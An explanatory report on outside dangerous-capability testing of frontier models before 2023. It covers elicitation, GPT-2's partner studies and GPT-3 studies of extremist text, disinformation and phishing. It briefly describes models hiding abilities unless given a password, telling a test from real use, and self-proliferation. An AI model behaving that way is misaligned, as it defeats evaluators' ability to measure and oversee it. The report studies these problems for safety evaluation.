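# External dangerous-capability testing of frontier AI models before 2023

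## What counts as outside testing for dangerous capabilities

External dangerous-capability testing is testing by people outside an AI company to find out whether its frontier models could cause serious harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series of text generators. A dangerous capability is one that could enable severe harm, such as the ability to attack computer systems, operate beyond human control or help someone make a weapon. An outside tester is any person or group that the developer does not employ, even if the developer selects or pays them.

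Much of the field's vocabulary was introduced after the first tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, lists the abilities that such tests should look for. It focuses on damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted risks of that size.

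### How models are made and who can reach them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word-fragment that could come next. To train it, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Abilities such as writing code or explaining chemistry develop during training without anyone programming them in, and the developer often discovers them only by trying the model out.

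After this process, a model can continue text but is not very good at following requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task or behaviour, such as answering questions or declining to help with a crime. Training a model to decline does not reliably remove the underlying ability. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) gathered evidence that harmful abilities developers had tried to train away came back when users found the right prompt, or when someone fine-tuned the model again on a few new examples.

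Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and offer a hosted interface through which users send and receive text. The developer can filter what goes in and out, limit the number of requests, change the model or cut a user off. This gives testers what Casper and colleagues call black-box access. They can run sets of test questions, write attacks by hand and try attacks that worked on other models. They cannot examine the computation inside the model, and they can fine-tune it only if the developer allows it, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5. An ordinary customer's account restricts testers further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards on a released product can hide how much the model could do without them, and that request limits can leave testers with too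 few trials for a reliable statistic.

Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without the company's filters, fine-tune it and study its internals. This is much better access, but most testers get it only on the day of release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Weights alone also don't give testers the training data, the training method or the results of the developer's own tests, which would help them decide where to look. Casper and colleagues group these as "outside-the-box" information.

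*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum that an informative audit needs, and points out that repeated queries reveal how a system would behave in use. This is very useful for a tester checking whether ordinary customers get biased answers. It is less useful for finding out whether a determined user could get more out of the model than ordinary customers do.

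### Three kinds of work called safety testing

Before 2023 developers and researchers used "safety testing" for at least three activities that answer different questions.

The most common kind of outside testing before 2023 measured bias, toxicity and error. Researchers gave a model a fixed set of prompts and counted how often it produced a slur, a stereotype or a false statement. The results describe the model's typical behaviour, and a model can do badly on these tests even if it is far too weak to help anyone with an attack.

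People also searched for prompts that make a model produce text its developer has forbidden, which is now usually called jailbreaking. A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the text is useful. A model can have broken safeguards and no dangerous capability in chemistry, for example if it gives confident but wrong instructions for making a nerve agent. A model that refuses the same request may still have all the relevant knowledge.

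A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause severe harm by its own actions or materially help a person to do so. Shevlane and colleagues list nine such capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, building other AI systems, situational awareness (for example, telling a test from real use) and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation overlaps with what other researchers call autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new servers and obtains the money or computing power to keep running without human help. Shevlane and colleagues use a separate term, alignment evaluation, for testing whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that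 somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals.

Dangerous-capability tests start from a scenario of harm, whereas an ordinary benchmark is usually a set of questions not based on a particular disaster. Beth Barnes described the method to Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a podcast episode of July 2024. Barnes founded METR, an evaluation organisation that began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and became independent in December 2023. Her team writes down how something very bad might happen, works out what the model would have to do at each stage, and turns those activities into tasks that it can run repeatedly. For autonomous replication, one such activity is finding computers on which to run a large model. These tasks still differ a lot from the real activities, because testers can't let a model commit real crimes to see whether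 it would succeed.

People applied the term "red teaming" to all of this work, which adds to the confusion. The term comes from military and computer-security practice and means a structured search for a system's flaws from an attacker's point of view. A red team may try to get a model to produce insults, bypass its safeguards or help with a pathogen, so readers need the details of an exercise to know what it tested.

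### Five questions for every case

The value of a test depends on who ran it and how independent they were, what ability they tested, whether they tested before release, what access and time they had, and whether they could publish their findings or influence the release. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) arrived at a similar list in *Outsider Oversight* after surveying audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. Every audit system in their survey gave auditors some way to get confidential information, while outsiders examining AI products mostly had no way to get it.

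Outside testers differ in how independent they are. Raji and colleagues call oversight "external" only when it comes from parties with no direct employment or contractual tie to the company under scrutiny, which rules out paid consultants. This report counts paid consultants as outside testers because the stricter definition would exclude many of the people who had early access to models before 2023. The broader definition makes the terms of each engagement important. Raji and colleagues warn that a company that controls publication can distort even a consultant's honest work, and they cite the conflicted reporting of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, a maker of hiring software.

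The ability tested matters because results for one ability do not carry over to another. A study of whether a model can write persuasive propaganda does not show whether it can find a flaw in software, and testing for that may require specialists and equipment that a propaganda study does not.

Pre-release access means use of a model before the public can use it. Outsiders without it can still discover a danger, but only after the developer has decided to release the model. Tests are better dated by when they began than by when they were published, because publication often trailed the work by months. Outside experts began testing GPT-4 in August 2022, for example, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until March 2023. Sorting tests by publication date would move that work into 2023 and understate how much testing took place in 2022.

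Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no chance to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Even in 2025, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. It would be unfair to blame a tester in 2020 for missing these later standards, but they show roughly how much time thorough testing requires.

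Whether outside testing influenced a developer's decisions is the hardest thing to establish from public documents. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish research access, in which outsiders study whatever interests them, from an external audit, which is meant to inform a judgement about whether deploying the model is safe. An outsider can have research access for months without anyone at the company waiting for the findings. The public record of outsiders' work is often a paragraph written by the developer in a system card, the report on risks, tests and safeguards that it publishes with a model.

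### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If a tester can repeatedly get a model to do something dangerous, the model has that ability, at least with that set-up. The success still needs checking, because the tester may have supplied the difficult step or the training data may have contained the answer. The test may also be a poor stand-in for the real-world task. Barnes pointed out, for example, that professional examinations predict a human doctor's competence much better than a model's.

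A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, received a poor prompt, or lacked a tool it needed. Researchers call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do elicitation. It includes better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it run code, use tools and act over many steps. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better on some tasks when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps. Earlier tests without such prompts would have underestimated its ability on those tasks.

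Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, puts numbers on the asymmetry. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers at some rate p or at half that rate. After n independent prompts with no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

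AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all and p is 1 percent, the factor is about 0.07, so a tester who started at even odds now puts the chance of the higher rate at about 7 percent. If p is 0.1 percent, the factor is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50 percent to about 44. A clean result is therefore good evidence of safety for frequent faults such as toxic language, but close to none for a rare and catastrophic behaviour. The common saying that tests can never show safety is too strong.

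Kaur's formula also shows how much more evidence skilled elicitation can provide. Suppose a procedure draws out the harmful behaviour nine times in ten if the model is dangerous and one time in ten if it is acceptably safe. If the procedure fails once to elicit the behaviour, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take roughly 4,400 passive prompts at the 0.1 percent rate. These figures are illustrative, and the nine-in-ten rate is hard to estimate because a tester needs models that certainly have the ability in question but do not readily show it.

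In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and their co-workers fine-tuned language models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often fully restored them. When the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, still often worked. They caution that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations do not exist, as may happen once a model surpasses the people who would write them. An ability that somebody hid on purpose may also differ from one that nobody has noticed. Still, the experiment gives a fair reason to discount a negative result from a tester who could only prompt the model.

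The same reasoning applies to developers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's own capability evaluation a lower bound, because someone with better software or more computing power may get further. Barnes said in 2024 that the field lacked good evidence of upper bounds, but that she had not seen one clever trick suddenly make a model vastly more capable. She had seen large gains, but they came more from developers' continued training. A negative result from weak elicitation is therefore uncertain, but not necessarily wrong.

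### The proposals of 2020

The idea that outsiders should check developers' work was in print well before GPT-4. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had authors from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes. It started from the premise that AI companies had published plenty of ethical principles, but nobody outside could tell whether the companies followed them.

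One remedy was third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor would have privileged and secure access to information that a company could not publish, and would check the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. The auditor might be a body with government-backed powers to punish, a set of government agencies, or a private expert organisation. In a weaker version, the company would audit itself and publish some of the results. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that techniques and best practices for auditing AI systems did not yet exist and that somebody would have to pay for the audits. They recommended a task force to research how to conduct and fund them.

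They recommended that developers run red-teaming exercises on their own systems and share their methods. But they noted that people who had not built a system might find it easier to think like its attacker, and that few developers had the relevant expertise. They suggested forming a community of red-teaming professionals from different organisations, and paying members of the public who reported bias or safety problems, as software companies already did for security flaws.

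These proposals fall just short of dangerous-capability testing. The audit was mainly meant to verify a developer's claims, so if the developer had said nothing about biological weapons, the auditor would have had no claim on that subject to check. Red teaming went further because its stated purpose was to find risks the developer had not foreseen, including deliberate misuse, but Brundage and colleagues left it largely to the developers themselves.

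*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* called again for outside audits in December 2021, and in 2022 Raji and colleagues complained that policymakers were still concentrating on audits that companies commissioned, paid for and controlled. When Brundage returned to the subject as lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessors still had roughly the access of an ordinary user and depended on the companies' goodwill for more.

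## GPT-2 in 2019 and its four university partners

In 2019, OpenAI let four outside groups study GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced the model in February but withheld the larger versions from the public, fearing that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) set out these reasons in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report that OpenAI published in August and expanded in November. The harms OpenAI feared are far smaller than the disasters that Shevlane and colleagues later had in mind, although their list of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion.

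### A release in four steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, which are roughly the weights in the network. The model with 124 million parameters (124M) came out in February 2019, the 355M model in May, the 774M model in August and the full 1.5 billion (1.5B) model in November. Larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably, so the company wanted to see what people did with each size before releasing the next. Meanwhile, its staff watched websites and forums with a history of disinformation. They found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this monitoring could miss a state or a sophisticated criminal group.

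In August OpenAI announced partnerships with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The partners were to study the 774M model and the unreleased 1.5B model. OpenAI planned to publish the 1.5B model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774M model, could change this plan. It did not specify which findings would be enough to change it.

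### What the partners signed

Partners received the model itself under a non-commercial agreement, access to a secure interface that returned text from the larger models, or both. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement so other developers could adapt it.

The licence was free and covered internal research on language, limited to a list of approved uses written for each partner. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and deliver a written report at the end. Thirty days before submitting a paper to a publisher, they had to send OpenAI the manuscript. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Either side could end the arrangement with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited.

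OpenAI had the right to block a paper only on safety grounds, not because it was embarrassing, but the summary mentions no outside arbiter to decide what counted as a safety ground. OpenAI negotiated extensively with prospective partners, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no single agreement would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms.

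### Cornell's survey of fake news stories

Sarah Kreps, of Cornell's government department, and Miles McCain studied whether readers would believe news stories that GPT-2 had written. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, also published in Al Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, describes how they first gave a publicly downloadable version of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. They picked the three most convincing of 20 continuations and showed them to readers in a survey of 500 people. In one group, 72 percent found GPT-2's text credible, compared with 83 percent for the real article. When Kreps and McCain repeated the exercise with the larger models, again picking the best texts by hand, about 75 percent of readers found the stories credible.

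A patient propagandist could hand-pick the model's best stories, but testing only hand-picked stories hides how often the model writes nonsense. For a survey in October 2019, OpenAI therefore generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same article. A short program removed advertisements and unfinished endings, and nobody selected the best results. Kreps and McCain recruited about 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

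The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. The 355M model scored significantly lower than the other two, whose scores were statistically indistinguishable. Many readers complained that they could not follow the logic of their story, and one 355M story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written their story.

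In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that these scores made it "more inclined" to release the full model, because the increase over the 774M model seemed low.

### What a small rise in credibility shows

The inference has some support. The 774M model was already public, so the practical question in November was what the full model would add, and by this measure it added very little. Three ratings from 1 to 4 add up to between 3 and 12, so one point on the final scale equals one grade on one question. The 0.19 gap between the two largest models is equivalent to about one reader in five raising a single answer by one grade.

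However, the size of the gain depends on which model is the baseline. OpenAI had released the 774M model in August, before this survey. Compared with the 355M model, the full model's gain was 0.84, more than four times its gain over the 774M model. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one can approve a large total increase through a series of small ones.

Averages also don't show how good the best texts are, which matters most to someone who can throw the rest away. Nineteen readers gave a 1.5B story full marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model. This is weak evidence of a difference, since the two sets of scores were nearly identical overall. The study's *Appendix* (2020) reports a p-value of 0.956 for the comparison. The earlier hand-picked stories had not shown a clear difference between the two models either. Kreps and McCain expected the difference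 in averages to become significant with more respondents, but that would not have made it any larger.

The credibility score may overstate the danger, because people can believe a story without changing their minds. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), which reported on the whole series of experiments, found that reading GPT-2's stories did little to alter people's views on policy. The score may also understate the danger, because a propagandist could gain a lot from a model that writes no better than a person but much faster. Solaiman and colleagues named the time and expertise needed to produce text of a given quality, with and without the model, as a key consideration, but the Cornell survey did not measure either. It also covered only one news event, in English, and did not test the impersonation or automated abuse that OpenAI had mentioned in February.

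The scores therefore support only the claim that the full model was not much better than the 774M model at writing unedited stories about North Korea. They do not show that either model was safe to release. OpenAI also cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse.

### Middlebury's extremist models

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) came closer to testing what a hostile user could do. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie started from a scenario in which extremists fine-tune a language model on their own literature and flood online discussions with its output, to introduce newcomers to an ideology or to signal to existing members.

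The researchers assembled four collections of text and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. The white-supremacist collection contained the manifestos of mass shooters and would-be shooters, and the jihadist one contained translated speeches by Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. The anarchist collection included 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy*. The Marxist-Leninist collection used older works by Lenin, Mao and others, because recent texts from Marxist-Leninist groups were rare.

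The researchers prompted each model to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. To get longer texts, they fed the last sentence of the answer back in as a new prompt, repeated this three times and joined the results, which gave them about 50 texts per model. They had no reliable way to score ideology directly, so they looked for each model's most distinctive words and used software to sort the texts by topic. The texts mostly fell into groups that matched the ideologies, although the right-wing group was hard to recognise with one of the sorting methods. There were also mistakes, such as an attack on Christianity by the white-supremacist model, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out such arguments in order to refute them.

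The team concluded that GPT-2 picked up the nuances of an ideology relatively quickly and could produce consistent text in its style. In its summary, OpenAI went further and said the study showed that extremist groups could misuse GPT-2. The experiment shows that fine-tuning could make the model generate recognisable propaganda, but a model that copied passages from its sources would also score well on distinctive words and topics. Newhouse and his colleagues had not yet tested whether readers found the texts convincing, though they planned to survey experts and laypeople. They also did not compare the model with what extremists could already do by hand, such as reposting the manifestos.

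They also ran the texts through Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In a small sample, Grover detected far fewer texts from the fine-tuned models than from ordinary GPT-2. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so it could be reasonable to suspect a network if Grover flagged even one or two percent of its posts.

OpenAI reported the Middlebury findings in the same post that released the full model, so it evidently did not consider evidence that people could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda a reason to withhold it. Middlebury's CTEC later studied GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic access programme, according to OODA Loop's *GPT-3, Neural Language Models and The Risks of Radicalization* (2022).

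### Bias and detection

The other two partnerships studied bias and detection rather than dangerous capabilities. The University of Oregon was developing prompts to reveal GPT-2's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could recognise text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and whether a detector for one model worked on another. Detection is a defence, although how well it works affects how much harm a propaganda model could do. The November report describes both projects but contains results only from Cornell and Middlebury.

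OpenAI's detector recognised text from the full model about 95 percent of the time. The company judged that too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, it had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 percent or more.

None of the four projects covered computer attacks, weapons or autonomous action. The omission was minor because GPT-2 had trouble keeping a news story consistent.

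### Whether the access was better than later testers got

The partners often had better technical access than later outside testers. A partner who had the model could fine-tune it, and the Texas project depended on doing so. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested that model three years later, so it lacked the method that Greenblatt, Roger and their co-workers later used to recover hidden abilities. The advantage is harder to judge for Middlebury, because Newhouse and his colleagues do not state in their method which size of GPT-2 they used, and by October 2019 anyone could fine-tune all but the largest.

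The partners also had more time. Cornell was surveying readers on the full model's stories by August, about three months before the model's release, and that is well over the minimum time in the European code. The partners could also publish their methods and numbers at length, and OpenAI said the Cornell result influenced the release.

Their independence was more limited. Kreps paid for the research from her own funds but had early access under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI generated the stories for the October survey. Brundage, then an OpenAI employee, co-authored the final paper. CTEC announced its study as a joint release with OpenAI. Under Raji and colleagues' strict definition, a partner bound by the agreement would not count as external.

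Another weakness of such arrangements, according to Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), is that testers may appear to risk losing access if they publish unflattering results. The paper proposed a neutral board to decide who gets a model early. There is no sign that OpenAI punished a GPT-2 partner, but it chose the partners, approved their uses of the model and had the right to end the agreement.

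### The students who rebuilt the model

Withholding a model protects the public only until others can build it. In August 2019 two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put their own 1.5B version of GPT-2 online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. The students had also recreated the training data, which OpenAI had not released. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading this dataset nearly 500,000 times a month that year. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described his own attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, but decided against publishing the model after talking to other researchers. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated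 GPT-2.

When Cornell ran its October survey, a similar model of the same size had been public for about two months, so even an alarming result could not have kept propagandists from using one. This weakens the case for the last stage of the release. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer workable, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

Cohen also said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's later tests cast doubt on that claim about detection, because a detector based on RoBERTa, a different kind of language model that was already public, consistently beat one based on a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity.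 OpenAI had also published sample texts from all four model sizes in May, so outsiders could work on detection without the full model.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise in the same article as a way to create precedents for handling more powerful systems. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful example. The copies helped outside testing in one way, because researchers could now download a 1.5B model to study without signing OpenAI's agreement or sending the company a manuscript for approval.

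## GPT-3 and the studies of extremism, disinformation and phishing

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. Outside testers could not download GPT-3 and had to use an API, a hosted interface that OpenAI opened only to selected companies and researchers. In 2020 and 2021, three outside teams used it to study whether GPT-3 could help extremists, disinformation campaigns and phishers, who send fraudulent emails to get people to click on a link or give up a password.

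### Access by application

OpenAI opened the interface in June 2020 as a private beta, a trial that people had to apply to join. The company said it was selling access partly to pay for its research, and that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. It also wanted to be able to cut off anyone who misused GPT-3. From the first day it banned harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). Before a customer could launch a product built on GPT-3, OpenAI reviewed its risks, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse.

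Academic researchers could apply through a separate programme. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants, but OpenAI was starting with "a very limited number" and mentioned results from partners at only three institutions: Middlebury, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI prioritised research on fairness and representation, so applicants who wanted to study attacks or weapons had lower priority.

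Researchers whom OpenAI kept waiting for access to GPT-3 had to find someone who already had it. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) wrote that OpenAI had put them off indefinitely despite repeated requests, while giving the media wide access. A colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their experiments. They could try only a fairly small number of examples and thought they might have missed serious problems. Marcus and Davis were looking for errors of understanding rather than dangers, but their complaint applies to both kinds of research.

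The private beta makes it hard to say which tests took place before release. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, researchers at Middlebury and companies such as Reddit tried the interface before its launch. OpenAI kept a waiting list until 18 November 2021, when it let developers in supported countries sign up directly, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported. All three teams published before that date, so they were studying a model that most people could not yet use directly, though more than 300 applications built on it were running by August 2021. The studies could have influenced how fast OpenAI widened access, but two of them came too late to influence its decision to start selling GPT-3.

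### Extremist text from a few examples

CTEC, the Middlebury centre that had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist literature in 2019, published the first of the three studies in September 2020. For *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) used OpenAI's academic programme to test how much easier GPT-3 would make the same work.

The researchers first asked GPT-3 factual questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group and the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division. Its answers were mostly accurate, and those about QAnon were neutral. The researchers then put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same QAnon questions, and the new answers consistently endorsed the theory. In this technique, called few-shot prompting, the user shows the model a few examples of the text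 they want, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights.

Few-shot prompting also worked for other formats. Given part of a thread from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that closed in 2017, GPT-3 continued the conversation in several voices and could start new threads on related themes. Given examples of anti-Semitic comments in Russian and instructions in English, it wrote more comments in Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes than it made in English. It also wrote polemics in the style of several ideologies when given only the opening of one mass shooter's manifesto.

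With GPT-2, CTEC had needed a large collection of manifestos and 10 to 12 hours of training on a modest rented machine. Each fine-tuned copy could express only one ideology and wrote only in the style of a manifesto. With GPT-3, a few tweets, paragraphs or forum posts were enough, and the user needed no technical skill. This is good evidence that the time and expertise required had fallen, because the same team had used both models for the task.

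The evidence about quality is weaker. McGuffie and Newhouse printed texts from their first or second attempt at each prompt rather than picking only the best results, but they chose which prompts to print and judged the texts themselves. They did not score the two models on a common set of prompts or ask readers to tell the model's posts from real ones. They recommended a survey on whether people would find such texts believable, and further tests of whether someone could fill a whole forum with them.

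McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's preventive measures strong and worried more about a copy of GPT-3 that lacked them. They reported no test of how often those measures would stop an extremist, so this part of their conclusion is closer to expert opinion than to a test result. OpenAI had allowed them to generate material that would have gotten an ordinary customer cut off.

### Six disinformation tasks at Georgetown

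In May 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a broader study by Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova. OpenAI gave the team free access to GPT-3, and the summary of a later talk (InfoconDB, *Disinformation At Scale*, 2021) mentions "six months of privileged access". If all six months fell before publication, access began by November 2020, within about five months of GPT-3's launch. Six months is several times the 20 business days in the later European code.

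The researchers tested how much of the writing in a disinformation campaign GPT-3 could take over. They took as their example the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that used hundreds of employees to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election. They divided such a campaign into six writing tasks and tried GPT-3 on each.

GPT-3 did best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little human help. It also did well at writing a medium-length story from a headline, and fine-tuning made the results more consistent. CSET worked with both GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Lohn told Breaking Defense (*Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, 2021) that a small dataset and half an hour of training were enough to turn "GPT" into a New York Times writer.

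For the third task, the team had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press articles to favour or attack a chosen side. One rewrite turned a report on the storming of the US Capitol into a story about a saddened President Trump who wanted his supporters to be peaceful. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported that the rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals. CSET rated GPT-3's performance as reasonably good but warned that this part of the study was small.

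GPT-3 easily copied the cryptic style of QAnon's messages, but CSET could not say how potential followers would react. Vice reported that, for ethical reasons, the team did not try these texts on the public. The fifth task was to write messages that would divide people by race or religion. A person working with GPT-3 could produce credible messages within minutes, and the model tended to use stereotypes and racist language. The sixth task was to change people's opinions, which the team tested with a survey.

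Most of these results describe what CSET called a human-machine team, in which a person writes a prompt, reads the output, and then changes the prompt or picks and edits the best texts. The researchers found that GPT-3 did much better with a skilled operator than alone, but they did not think any existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency. Buchanan said in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) that GPT-3's real power was scale, because an operator could try many versions of a message.

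The study also shows why a model's score on an ordinary benchmark can be a poor measure of its dangers. GPT-3 often lost track of what it was writing about, made false statements and drifted towards extreme views. These faults are serious in a research assistant, and Marcus and Davis had good reason to complain about them. CSET considered them much less of a problem in disinformation, where false claims are deliberate and QAnon's followers were already used to vague messages.

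### The persuasion survey

CSET had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers chose which arguments to use. The sample was 1,171 Americans according to Dunhill's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (2021), but about 1,700 according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on a talk by Lohn and Musser.

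According to Dunhill, respondents found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time, and 70 percent of the time when the statements matched their own views. CSET reports that the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they saw five short messages against sanctions. Dunhill also writes that, on one issue, people became 54 percent more likely to agree with a position after reading about it.

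Both are relative changes, so the number of people who changed their minds depends on how many held the view to begin with. A doubling could mean a rise from 5 to 10 percent or from 20 to 40. Many people may also have no firm opinion on sanctions on China, so five one-sided messages could sway them more easily than on abortion or gun control.

The arguments were also fairly ordinary. One message in *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021) calls sanctions "senseless self-harm" that would make it harder for China to cooperate on climate change, which a newspaper columnist could have written. The survey is therefore evidence that GPT-3 could write persuasive political messages, but it did not test whether readers would believe an invented fact.

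Musser thought that the weakness of some of the arguments made the result more worrying. If mediocre messages can shift opinions, a campaign could rely on quantity. Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of such a campaign, assuming it wrote 1 percent of the messages on a platform with 850 million a day. At about 1.5 seconds per message, this would take around 150 copies of GPT-3 running all day, at about $50 an hour each, or $65 million a year. The campaign would also need about 350,000 accounts if each posted once an hour.

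A government could afford that, but the accounts would be hard to create and keep hidden. CSET therefore recommended that defenders look for networks of fake accounts instead of trying to tell from the text whether a machine wrote it. If accounts are the bottleneck, a better writing tool may also add less to a campaign than its performance on the study's six tasks would suggest.

### The phishing test in Singapore

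Phishing tests can measure how people act on a text as well as what they think of it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2021, four members of Singapore's Government Technology Agency presented a comparison between phishing emails produced with GPT-3 and those from their usual manual process. *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team combined GPT-3 with a commercial service that analyses people's personalities from public information.

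The team tested both processes in three authorised exercises with 25, 117 and 10 targets, or 152 people in total. A post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails*, repeats a press account that gives 200. The team first sent a general email to find people who would click on a link. It then sent personalised emails to a few of those who seemed susceptible and counted how many clicked and how many also submitted data.

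Lim said that the process using GPT-3 "significantly outperformed" the manual one in two of the three exercises and narrowly lost the third, SC Media reported. The click rate with personalised emails reached 60 percent in the first exercise.

That 60 percent is three people out of five. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 percent, so the true rate is very uncertain. The team had also picked these five people because they seemed likely to fall for phishing, which makes a high rate unsurprising. There was nothing to compare the rate with, because the manual process had done so badly in the first stage that the team left it out of the second.

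The comparison in the first stage is more useful, but one of its three exercises had only ten targets. The first stage also compared two whole processes, so a difference could have come from the choice of pretext or the personality service as well as from GPT-3. People curated and edited the model's emails before sending them because the first drafts were unreliable. One asked a target to return a form by a date in 2018. A browser warning about the website used for the GPT-3 emails affected one exercise and may have made the machine process look worse than it was.

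In a later experiment, however, emails from newer language models were effective but not quite as convincing as manually designed ones, according to TechTarget's *Researchers put LLMs to the test in phishing email experiment* (2023). The resulting paper, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), reported click rates of 43 to 81 percent for emails that combined GPT with a manual design method. The Singapore test therefore does not establish that GPT-3 wrote better phishing emails than people. The claim that GPT-3 saved time is more plausible, and that could matter a lot to an attacker who emails thousands of people.

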